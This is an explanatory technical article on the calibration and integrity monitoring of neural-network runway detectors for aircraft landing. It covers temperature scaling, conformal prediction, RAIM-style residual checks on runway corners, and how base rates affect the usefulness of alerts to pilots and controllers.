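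"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" attributes the overconfidence of large networks to what happens late in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during this phase while the quality of the probabilities got worse. All of the paper's results assume that the images used to choose $T$, the temperature that adjusts the network's confidence after training, come from the same distribution as the test images.

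Ovadia and colleagues dropped that assumption. They trained and calibrated networks on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs distorted in one of 16 ways, such as blurring, at one of five strengths. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distorted sets. A quarter of the sets had an ECE above the upper quartile. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

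| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but less as the distortion grew. On ad-click data, it made calibration worse. When the researchers randomly replaced some input values, the median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without. The ensembles did best overall on the images, and five members gave most of the benefit, though their calibration also got worse as the shift increased. Methods that were well calibrated on clean test data usually weren't well calibrated on shifted data, so an engineer can't choose a method for fog by comparing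 results from clear days.

### What has improved since

Temperature scaling was still the most widely used way to correct a model's confidence after training in 2026, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), but it can still fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one group of models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped somewhat. A Gaussian-process output layer, which can become less certain as inputs move away from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

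That last result points to the main line of progress, which is to let the correction depend on the input. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, did this for detectors that find cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. They measured how closely the detector's internal features for each object resembled those of correctly detected training objects, and used this "density" to adjust the confidence. They fitted everything on clean data and then tested it on ten kinds of corruption at three severities. For object detectors, ECE compares confidence with the share of boxes that match a real object. These are the results for the camera-based detector, in per cent:

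| Correction | Clean data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted per class | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| The same, with density | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Isotonic regression uses a step function that never decreases to replace each score with an observed frequency. The error on corrupted data fell from 12.3% to 7.2%, but nearly all of that drop came from this more flexible correction and from fitting it separately for each class. A runway detector has only one class, so separate fits can't help it. Density helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore, where it reduced the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

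Ensembles did badly in this study. Even on clean data their error was 9.1%, worse than with no correction, because the step that merged the members' boxes often treated neighbouring objects as one. That should matter less with a single runway in view, but it suggests that the 2019 results for classifiers may not apply to detectors.

Other methods change how the model is trained. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives on small photographs at every level of distortion. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage extends to images from a landing camera.

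The closest evidence for runways comes from Klushyn and colleagues, most of whom work at Airbus. They took a trained detector, left its corner predictions unchanged and added outputs that estimate the size, direction and shape of the uncertainty around each corner. They then scaled these estimates with a temperature for each corner, fitted on held-out approach images. On familiar data, the stated and observed coverage agreed closely, whether the runway looked small or large in the image. The uncertainty estimates for the resulting aircraft position were less well calibrated. They rely on a linear approximation of how pixel errors affect position, which becomes inaccurate at long range, and they treat the camera's measurements as exact.

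Klushyn and colleagues then ran the system on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas airport. The detector failed in several images, and the predicted uncertainty did not consistently rise when it failed. The test covered only one sequence and gave no error rate, but a crew would most need the alert in this situation. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a navigation filter, which weights each sensor by its stated uncertainty, would give the camera too much weight in such conditions. They call for separate checks on the input or on the navigation solution.

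It is also hard to tell from published results which conditions a claim of good calibration covers. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a new runway image dataset, notes that work on vision-based landing typically uses private data or a single simulator and rarely describes the operational design domain in detail.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction builds an interval from the errors on held-out images, and its guarantee doesn't require the errors to be Gaussian or the network's own uncertainty to be right.

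Suppose engineers have 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. They measure how far off the predicted runway edge is on each, sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 3 pixels. In service, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 3 pixels. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. The chance that it ranks 90th or lower is 90%, and in that case it can't be larger than 3 pixels. In general, for $n$ held-out images and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the margin $q$ is the error with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, and

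$$P\big(|y - \mu| \le q\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The argument works only if the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally probable. If the 99 images are clear and the new one is foggy, its error will probably rank near the top, and the guarantee no longer applies. Collecting many images doesn't help if they come from few flights, because thousands of consecutive images from three approaches resemble one another far more than they resemble images from a fourth.

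Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all images. If one image in ten is hazy, an interval with 90% coverage could contain the edge on 95% of clear images but only 45% of hazy ones.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the first stage of a landing system. In this stage, a detector draws a box around the runway and the system crops the image to that box. A second network then locates the runway's corners in the cropped image, so the box has to contain the whole runway. The team trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on both synthetic and real images.

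They wanted a box that contained the whole runway at least 70% of the time. The runway can extend past any of the box's four sides, so they allowed each side a quarter of the 30% error rate, or 7.5%. They tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to the box's size.

| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin per side, pixels | Standard score | Score if the box must contain the whole runway |
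|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | – | – | 96.88 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.06% | 8.76 | 92.67 | 56.86 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.88% | 12.18 | 96.17 | 55.84 |
| YOLOv6, none | – | – | 98.13 | 1.31 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.73% | 7.03 | 95.09 | 55.75 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.93% | 9.89 | 96.71 | 52.71 |

Both scores are versions of mean average precision, which goes up to 100 and combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of runways found. The original detectors scored almost perfectly on overlap, yet their boxes nearly always cut off some of the runway. Adding a margin of 7 to 12 pixels corrected this in about three quarters of cases. Coverage exceeded the target because splitting the error rate four ways is cautious.

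A landing system would need far more than 70%, and raising the target would widen the margins. Zouzou and colleagues also state that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the test conditions. A fixed margin is the same on every image, so the crew can't use it to tell which image is bad. Dividing each held-out error by the network's predicted standard deviation before sorting makes the margin vary between images, but its width then depends again on an estimate that may fail in fog.

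In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used a related method, conformal risk control, to choose the confidence threshold of a road-scene detector so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With a threshold set using data from clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of weather and time of day brought the miss rate back within 20%, but the detector then made 43 to 117 false detections per image at night.

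Separate thresholds also require the system to know the conditions, and the camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't isolate fog. An aircraft has other sources, such as the clock and weather reports, although a report for the airport may not describe the air between the camera and the runway. Taylor and colleagues also found underconfidence in fog, where boxes with a calibrated probability of about 9% were real objects 17% of the time. Engineers therefore can't simply lower all of a model's scores in bad weather on the assumption that it is overconfident.

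### The effect on alerts

In an invented example, a runway monitor raises an alert whenever the detector's confidence is below 0.9, before any filtering over time. In clear weather the scores are calibrated, so 1% of answers with a score of 0.99 are wrong, as are 5% of those with a score of 0.95. In fog, the detector produces each score as often as in clear weather, but more of the answers at each score are wrong.

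| Score | Images | Alert? | Wrong in clear weather | Wrong in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | No | 8 | 96 |
| 0.95 | 100 | No | 5 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 60 | Yes | 12 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 40 | Yes | 16 | 22 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **41** | **162** |

In clear weather the monitor alerts on 10% of images and misses 13 of the 41 errors. In fog it still alerts on 10% of images, because the scores are the same, but it misses 116 of the 162 errors. The last column below shows what would happen if engineers could recalibrate the scores perfectly for fog and kept the threshold at 0.9.

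| | Clear weather | Fog, scores unchanged | Fog, scores recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with an alert | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Errors missed | 32% | 72% | 0% |
| Error rate among accepted images | 1.4% | 12.9% | None accepted |
| Alerts with a real error behind them | 28% | 46% | 16% |

An operator who tracks only the number of alerts would notice no change in the fog. The alerts would even seem to have improved, because nearly half of them would correspond to real errors, up from about a quarter.

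Recalibration removes the misses only because every image is now rejected. Even on the best group of images, the detector is right only 88% of the time, which is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would accept 800 images, including 96 errors. Recalibration doesn't make the detector more accurate, so the designer has to choose between a function that is unavailable in fog and one that is wrong on about one in eight of the images it accepts.

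## Checking a model's output against known geometry

A runway's corners have published coordinates, so only certain arrangements of four points in an image can be a view of that runway. If a network's four predicted corners match none of those arrangements, at least one is wrong, even if the network assigns them high confidence. Satellite navigation receivers run a similar check on their measurements, using a method known in aviation since the late 1980s, according to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*.

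### How a satellite receiver checks itself

The method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A GPS receiver measures its distance from each satellite and solves for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. With four satellites, it can find a solution that fits exactly even if one distance is wrong. Additional satellites can expose the error because the distances may no longer fit a single solution. According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?*, the check needs at least five satellites, and removing a single bad one needs at least six.

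*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on the next version of the method, explains the idea in one dimension. Two instruments measure the same position, and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One reads 0 and the other reads 10. The best estimate is the average, 5, but the receiver shouldn't use it. The difference between the readings, divided by √2, should also have a standard deviation of 1, but its value here is about 7. At least one instrument is almost certainly faulty, and the receiver can detect this without knowing the true position. If both instruments were off by 10 units in the same direction, though, the difference would look normal.

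Engineers set the threshold for such a test from the false-alert rate they can permit. In navigation, false alerts include those caused by ordinary noise while the receiver is working as designed. Lee and Van Dyke give the rest of the arithmetic for ordinary RAIM in *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159*. The receiver must detect 99.9% of position errors larger than a specified bound, whichever satellite is at fault. Satellites develop hidden faults about 10⁻⁴ times per hour, so large errors go undetected about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour.

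Ordinary RAIM supports only lateral guidance. *Advanced RAIM* gives these figures for LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach with vertical guidance down to a decision height of 200 feet:

| Quantity | Meaning | LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error that is safe for the operation | 35 m vertical, 40 m horizontal |
| Time to alert | The longest permitted delay before the alert | 6 seconds |
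| Integrity risk | The permitted probability of an error above the alert limit with no timely alert | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Permitted false-alert rate | The permitted probability that the receiver's test raises an alert when there is no fault | 4 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Protection level | A bound on the position error, which the receiver computes in flight | Must stay below the alert limit |

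The false-alert figure is a design assumption. It is half of the 8 × 10⁻⁶ that international standards allow for loss of service from all causes.

The receiver can't measure its position error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. The probability that the true error exceeds the protection level without an alert is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. The protection level depends on the satellites' positions, failure rates and usual signal noise, so the receiver can predict it before the approach begins.

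A pilot can get an alert either because the measurements disagree or because the receiver has too few well-placed satellites for their agreement to prove much. FAA's *TSO-C129a, Airborne Supplemental Navigation Equipment Using the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, an equipment standard, requires receivers to indicate both conditions. Manufacturers may delay the alarm to reduce nuisance alarms if other data, such as inertial measurements, can support the position in the meantime. In one of the standard's tests, the error in the measured distance to one satellite grows by 26.6 metres a minute, and the alarm limit is 0.3 nautical miles. The receiver must raise the alarm between 8 minutes 8 seconds and 9 minutes 38 seconds after the error starts to grow, and it fails the test if the alarm comes earlier or later. FAA's *AC 20 138D Change 1* notes that the agency has since cancelled the standard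 for new approvals.

A probability like 10⁻⁷ is too small to confirm by counting failures. GPS World equates it to roughly one event in 47.5 years of back-to-back 150-second approaches. The figure has to be based on assumed fault rates, which for satellites come from long monitoring records.

### The same test on runway corners

Valentin and colleagues adapted RAIM to their corner-finding network by replacing the distances to satellites with pixel coordinates. The system processes each image in five steps:

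1. The network computes a heat map for each corner, a coarse grid with higher values where the corner is more likely to be. The predicted corner $(u_k, v_k)$ is the average grid position weighted by these values, so it can fall between pixels. A separate output gives the standard deviations $\sigma_{u,k}$ and $\sigma_{v,k}$.
2. A solver finds the pose (the aircraft's position and orientation) that best fits the predicted corners, giving less weight to coordinates with a large standard deviation.
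3. The program projects the known corners back into the image from that pose, which gives the points $(\tilde u_k, \tilde v_k)$. The gaps between predicted and reprojected points are the residuals.
4. It divides each residual by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
5. If the sum is above a threshold, the monitor rejects the whole image.

The sum in step 4 is

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left[ \frac{(u_k - \tilde u_k)^2}{\sigma_{u,k}^2} + \frac{(v_k - \tilde v_k)^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2} \right]$$

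If the network's errors are independent, Gaussian and as large as it predicts, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared standard normal variables. Four corners give eight coordinates, but the solver has already adjusted six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, to make the residuals small. That leaves two degrees of freedom, and the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ is then simply

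$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

For a false-flag rate of 0.1% per image, the threshold is $-2 \ln 0.001 \approx 13.8$.

Valentin and colleagues trained three standard image networks on 10,093 images from the Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) dataset and used another 1,261 for validation. The networks' average errors were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels with the heat-map method, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels with a conventional output layer. The team cropped every image to contain the whole runway, so these results assume that an earlier stage has already found it.

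The smallest of the three networks, which they used for the remaining tests, was well calibrated but slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, the true errors are about 1.2 times as large as predicted, which multiplies $T$ by 1.44. The false-flag rate rises to $e^{-13.8/2.88}$, or about 0.8%. The table repeats the calculation for other mismatches, at 30 images a second:

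| True errors compared with predicted errors | Images flagged with no fault | Flags per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller | 0.002% | 0.04 |
| As predicted | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 20% larger | 0.8% | 15 |
| 50% larger | 4.6% | 84 |

Even 1.8 flags a minute is too many to pass straight to a pilot, so the system would also need a rule for repeated flags.

Overconfidence raises the number of flags, while underconfidence lowers it and makes the test less sensitive to real faults. Suppose a misplaced corner leaves a combined residual of 5 pixels. If the predicted standard deviations are 1 pixel, $T$ is 25 and the monitor rejects the image. If they are 1.5 pixels, $T$ is about 11 and the image passes.

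Valentin and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They correctly explain that standard deviations that are too small inflate the statistic and cause excessive alerts. But they then recommend slight underconfidence to keep the test sensitive, accepting more false alarms, when underconfidence actually makes the test less sensitive and reduces false alarms. Their printed algorithm is also reversed. It rejects an image when the chi-squared density at $T$ is above a threshold, but with two degrees of freedom the density is highest at zero, so it would reject the images that fit best. In the follow-up paper, Bruvik and colleagues correctly state the test as an upper-tail test, in which the monitor rejects large residuals. There is still a case for slight underconfidence, because standard deviations that are too small also make the protection level too small.

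### The 184-metre test

To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues first computed $T$ for the unmodified validation images, and the values closely followed the chi-squared curve. They then displaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the size of the error in their example failure, and recomputed $T$. On their plot, the values for the displaced runways are clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose could make a runway of the known length fit both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones.

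This is good evidence that the monitor can catch a gross error of this kind. But the paper reports no detection rate and covers only one size of displacement, so the smallest error the monitor can reliably catch is unknown. The displaced points also kept the standard deviations from the original, good predictions. In a real failure, the network might predict larger standard deviations for the far corners, which would lower $T$ and make the fault harder to detect.

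The displaced far end involves two corners, and four corners aren't enough to guarantee detection of a two-corner fault. Two corners have four coordinates that can be wrong, but only two degrees of freedom remain to reveal the error, so some combinations of errors leave no residual. Guaranteeing detection requires at least five points, so Bruvik and colleagues monitor only single-corner faults when they have four.

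### How large an undetected error could be

An image that passes the test can still contain a fault too small to trigger it. Bruvik and colleagues compute a protection level for each direction by adding an allowance for such a fault to an allowance for ordinary noise:

$$\text{PL} = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the residual, in standard deviations, at which a fault has a specified small chance of passing the check. The factor $g$ converts this residual into metres of position error for the most harmful single-corner fault. The second term multiplies the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the estimated position by a factor $k$ that depends on the permitted risk.

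The simulation used a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with image errors of 1 pixel. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the protection level along the approach path was over 700 metres. Seen head-on, a movement along the path changes the image in nearly the same way as a small change in pitch, so the two are hard to separate. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the along-path protection level fell below 140 metres, and the levels were about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. The height level is well within the 35-metre limit for LPV-200, but the along-path level is still far above the 40-metre horizontal limit. The simulation also allowed an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, fifty times what LPV-200 allows.

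More points would reduce the protection level. At 1 kilometre, the along-path level fell from over 400 metres with four points to under 26 metres with thirty. This reduction assumes that the points' errors are independent, which is doubtful if one network finds all thirty along the same two painted edges.

The calculation also assumes that each corner has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being faulty, and no operating record supports that number. In Lee and Van Dyke's arithmetic, a test that misses one fault in a thousand achieves a 10⁻⁷ probability of an undetected fault only because satellite faults are rare. If a network produced a fault on one approach in a hundred, the same test would miss a fault on one approach in 100,000.

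### Errors that all the corners share

At an airport with two identical parallel runways 400 metres apart, a network could find the corners of the wrong runway. The four corners would be correct relative to one another, so the solver would find a pose that fits them almost perfectly. $T$ would stay low, even though the estimated position would be 400 metres to one side of the true one. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* (Thys, Macabiau and colleagues) lists this among the main integrity threats to camera navigation, along with matching a feature to the wrong known coordinates. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test becomes weaker as the corners' errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors.

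Satellite receivers have the same limitation. According to a study for the FAA, comparing a constellation's satellites with one another does not reveal an error in the data on the whole constellation's orientation relative to the Earth. Advanced RAIM can compare constellations run by different operators, and its designers consider simultaneous faults across constellations unlikely enough to neglect. The camera system cannot make an equivalent comparison, because all its corners come from one image and one network.

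The check therefore needs information from outside the image, and each source covers different errors:

- An inertial unit can supply the aircraft's orientation, which reduces the unknowns from six to three and leaves five degrees of freedom. If the camera slips in its mount, all four corners shift in the same direction. A solver that is free to adjust the orientation explains the shift as a turn of the aircraft, but with the orientation fixed, a large enough shift leaves residuals. The unit can also expose a sudden 400-metre jump in position.
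- A barometric altimeter can expose a wrong height, but not a wrong runway at the same elevation.
- A second camera helps if it fails under different conditions. Electronics360's *Optically aided autonomous landing of aircraft* (2026) describes a German system, C2Land, that combines a visible-light camera with an infrared one. Both cameras would still see two parallel runways.
- Satellite navigation would easily expose a 400-metre error, as long as it is working.

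That last condition is a problem because Thys and colleagues want the camera for approaches where interference has cut off satellite signals. Their design runs two navigation solutions in parallel. One combines satellite, inertial and barometric data, and the other replaces the satellite data with camera data. The system switches to the camera solution when satellite service fails. Keeping the two separate prevents camera faults from corrupting the satellite solution, and would also let a monitor compare them while both are available. But both solutions use the same inertial unit and altimeter, so a fault in either device could affect both.

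Airbus is also developing a camera system as an additional, independent source of position, according to SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026). If such a camera disagrees with the satellite receiver, the monitor can detect that one of them is wrong but can't identify which. It needs a third source to do that, just as RAIM needs a sixth satellite to remove a bad one.

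## Why most alerts about rare hazards are unnecessary

If a runway camera is right on nearly every approach, its monitor has very few real errors to detect and far more good approaches on which it could raise a false alert. Most of its alerts can therefore be unnecessary even if it raises them on only a small fraction of good approaches.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that have a real hazard behind them. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a hit, an alert with the hazard $H$ present, by the probability of any alert:

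$$\text{PPV} = P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Here $A$ is an alert and $P(H)$ is the base rate, the probability of the hazard before anyone knows about the alert. The rule is simpler in odds, the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard:

$$\frac{P(H \mid A)}{P(\neg H \mid A)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \neg H)}$$

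The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the monitor separates hazards from everything else. Designers can improve it, but they usually can't change the base rate.

Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and a monitor detects it 99% of the time but also raises one unnecessary alert per 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours, the monitor raises an average of 0.99 true alerts and 100 unnecessary ones, so roughly one alert in a hundred is true. Calculating with odds gives the same result. If each flight hour is treated as one case, the odds of the hazard before an alert are about 1 to 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.001 = 990, so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 101.

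A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get an alert about every 15 months, or 24 over a 30-year career. About four in five such pilots would never get a true one.

Better detection hardly changes this. Even a monitor that caught every hazard would only raise the PPV from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be true, unnecessary alerts must be as rare as detected hazards, about a hundred times rarer than in the example:

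| Unnecessary alerts | Number in 100,000 hours | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 100 | 1% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 10 | 9% |
| 1 per 101,000 hours | 0.99 | 50% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 0.1 | 91% |

Engineers have to express both rates in the same unit. For the geometric check on runway corners, even a false-flag rate of 0.1% per image meant 108 false flags an hour.

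*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument about cars. Engineers already had cheap, reliable radars and accurate algorithms for some types of crash, such as rear-end collisions. The paper shows that even when a warning system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, only a small proportion of its alarms will precede a real collision, because collisions are so rare. Experience with other technologies had also shown that people dislike false warnings, so a sensitive detector could still make an ineffective alarm.

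### What test accuracy leaves out

Suppose engineers test a runway monitor on 1,000 approaches with a dangerous position error and 1,000 without. It detects 990 of the errors and alerts on 10 of the good approaches. Its accuracy and PPV in the test are both 99%. If the error occurs on one approach in 10,000 in service, the PPV drops to about 1%. The monitor is the same, but the engineers built the test set with a base rate of 50%.

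Accuracy is a poor measure in a test with the natural mix of approaches, because a monitor that never alerted would be right on 99.99% of them. The unnecessary-alert rate on good approaches is more useful, but showing that it is very low takes a lot of data. If the monitor raises no alerts on 1,000 good approaches, engineers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. To support a PPV of one half in this example, they would need about 30,000 good approaches without an alert.

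The FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close, shows the same gap between accuracy and PPV. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, calculated both measures from a test on recorded Chicago traffic. The test covered about 11,000 "encounters", pairs of aircraft that came within 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet. Engineers had shifted the recorded tracks in time to create enough conflicts, so the base rate was partly their choice.

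| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 98.9% |
| Other encounters with an alert | 5.3% |
| Encounters judged correctly | 94.8% |
| Alerts with a real conflict behind them | 24.5% |

The 94.8% accuracy depends heavily on how far apart two aircraft can be and still count as an encounter. Many of the pairs for which the program correctly gave no alert would not worry a controller. When Rein and colleagues gave it no credit for correctly withholding alerts, its accuracy fell to 24.4%.

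Base rates also vary in service. They depend on the phase of flight, because a position error of 100 metres is dangerous just before touchdown but may be harmless ten miles out. Large errors are also more common at airports with worn markings or fog. The table uses invented base rates for a monitor that alerts on 99% of approaches with a dangerous error and on 0.1% of the others.

| Conditions | Approaches with a dangerous error | PPV |
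|---|---|---|
| Clear day, fresh markings | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Clear day, worn markings | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Low sun on wet asphalt | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Fog | 1 in 50 | 95% |

In practice, the unnecessary-alert rate would also change with conditions, as it did for Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution monitor, so the PPV in bad weather could be much lower than in the table.

Figures from air traffic control vary just as widely. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts at American en route centres, compared with 44% at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the shares were 91% and 61%. They inferred these shares from how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. In West African upper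 airspace, experts reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, 2024).

### Responding to alerts

Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on an alerting system. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is getting on with other work when no alert sounds, trusting that there is no hazard. Unnecessary alerts should mainly reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), while missed hazards should reduce reliance, so that people check more when no alert sounds.

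Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested compliance in four experiments with 256 students. In a simulated chemical plant, the students did other tasks while an alarm system inspected containers. The alarm detected 80% of the bad containers and went off for 40% of the good ones. The experimenters varied only the share of bad containers, from about 5% to about 82%, which raised the positive predictive value (PPV) from 0.1 to 0.9.

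In the first experiment, the students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 responded to only about 16% of them, while those with a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 responded to almost all. Of the 35 students with a PPV of 0.5 or lower, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Students lost two points for either a miss or a needless response, so ignoring every alarm was the best strategy when fewer than half were true. The same strategy would be dangerous during a landing, where missing a hazard is far worse than responding needlessly.

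The results changed when other students could check the container's heat image. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work, but they checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false (a PPV of 0.1). Nobody in the 0.1 group ignored nearly all the alarms, and the group made the right decision on 98% of them. The 0.7 group complied without checking more often and was right on only 82%. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds had little effect. Adding another task had a larger effect, and students with a PPV of 0.1 went back to ignoring most alarms, although checking was still the most common response among those with a PPV of 0.3. Crews are busy during landing, so they might behave more like the students with the added task.

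These results are hard to apply to a cockpit alert with a PPV of 1%. That is a tenth of the lowest value tested, but the alerts would also be much rarer. The students with a PPV of 0.1 had about 42 alarms in each 13-minute session, so they learned quickly how often the alarm was wrong. A pilot with one alert every 15 months would have to learn this from training or colleagues.

The evidence from working controllers is more reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to examine 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. They did not find that controllers at facilities with more false alerts missed more true ones or responded later, as would be expected if those controllers had stopped believing the alerts. They also found no link between false alerts and actual losses of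 separation.

Controllers in the study also often acted before the alert. They already watch the traffic on radar, so they can judge an alert quickly and don't depend on it to discover a conflict. Crews flying in cloud might not have a similar way to check for a camera error. The study also compared only five facilities, which is a small sample, and about half the alerts were true, a far higher share than is usual for rare hazards.

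It may also matter whether people understand why an alert went off. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee compared two kinds of needless collision warning in a driving simulator. Random warnings that drivers couldn't explain reduced their trust and compliance. Warnings increased both when they were about situations that the algorithm classified as hazardous but the driver did not. In cockpit terminology, the random warnings were false alerts and the others were nuisance alerts. A crew might similarly forgive a needless runway alert when the sun is in the camera, but not one triggered by an obscure internal value of the network.

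Frequent false conflict alerts may also lead controllers to disregard every alarm with the same sound, according to the West African study.

### Checking when no alert sounds

Unnecessary alerts may also affect what people do between alerts. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no automated help and others had a perfect alarm. Two more groups had alarms that were right on 60% of the 80 trials but made opposite mistakes:

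| Alarm | True alarms | Unnecessary alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to unnecessary alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 |

When the first alarm was silent, its users controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect alarm did. This suggests that they were watching the gauge even though they had no reason to, as their alarm never missed a failure. They also detected failures less well than students with the miss-prone alarm or no alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that unnecessary alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign of an effect on reliance, though they hadn't designed their experiments specifically to look for one.

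Designers who lower an alert's threshold get fewer misses but more unnecessary alerts. Wickens and Colcombe studied this trade-off in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, giving student pilots a tracking task similar to flying and a traffic display with an alert. In one experiment, the basic version of the alert produced 10 misses and 10 unnecessary alerts in 80 encounters. In the next, a version with a lower threshold produced 4 misses and 16 unnecessary alerts. The pilots complied less with the second version, but they performed better on the tracking task and judged conflicts more accurately.

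This doesn't contradict Dixon and colleagues' result. The lower threshold also removed more than half of the misses, which gave the pilots a good reason to check the traffic less. The study supports accepting some extra unnecessary alerts to avoid misses, but even the second version had a PPV of 72%, so the study doesn't show whether a hundred unnecessary alerts for each true one would be acceptable.

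Checking less is also risky. The monitor in the 100,000-hour example misses one hazard in a hundred, which amounts to one undetected hazard every ten million hours. Pilots would have good reason to trust it when it gives no alert, so they would be badly placed to notice a hazard it missed.

### The 70% figure

A well-known result from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon seems to offer a minimum standard for imperfect alerts. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect automated aid. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line of these scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which the aid was more likely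 to hurt performance than to help it.

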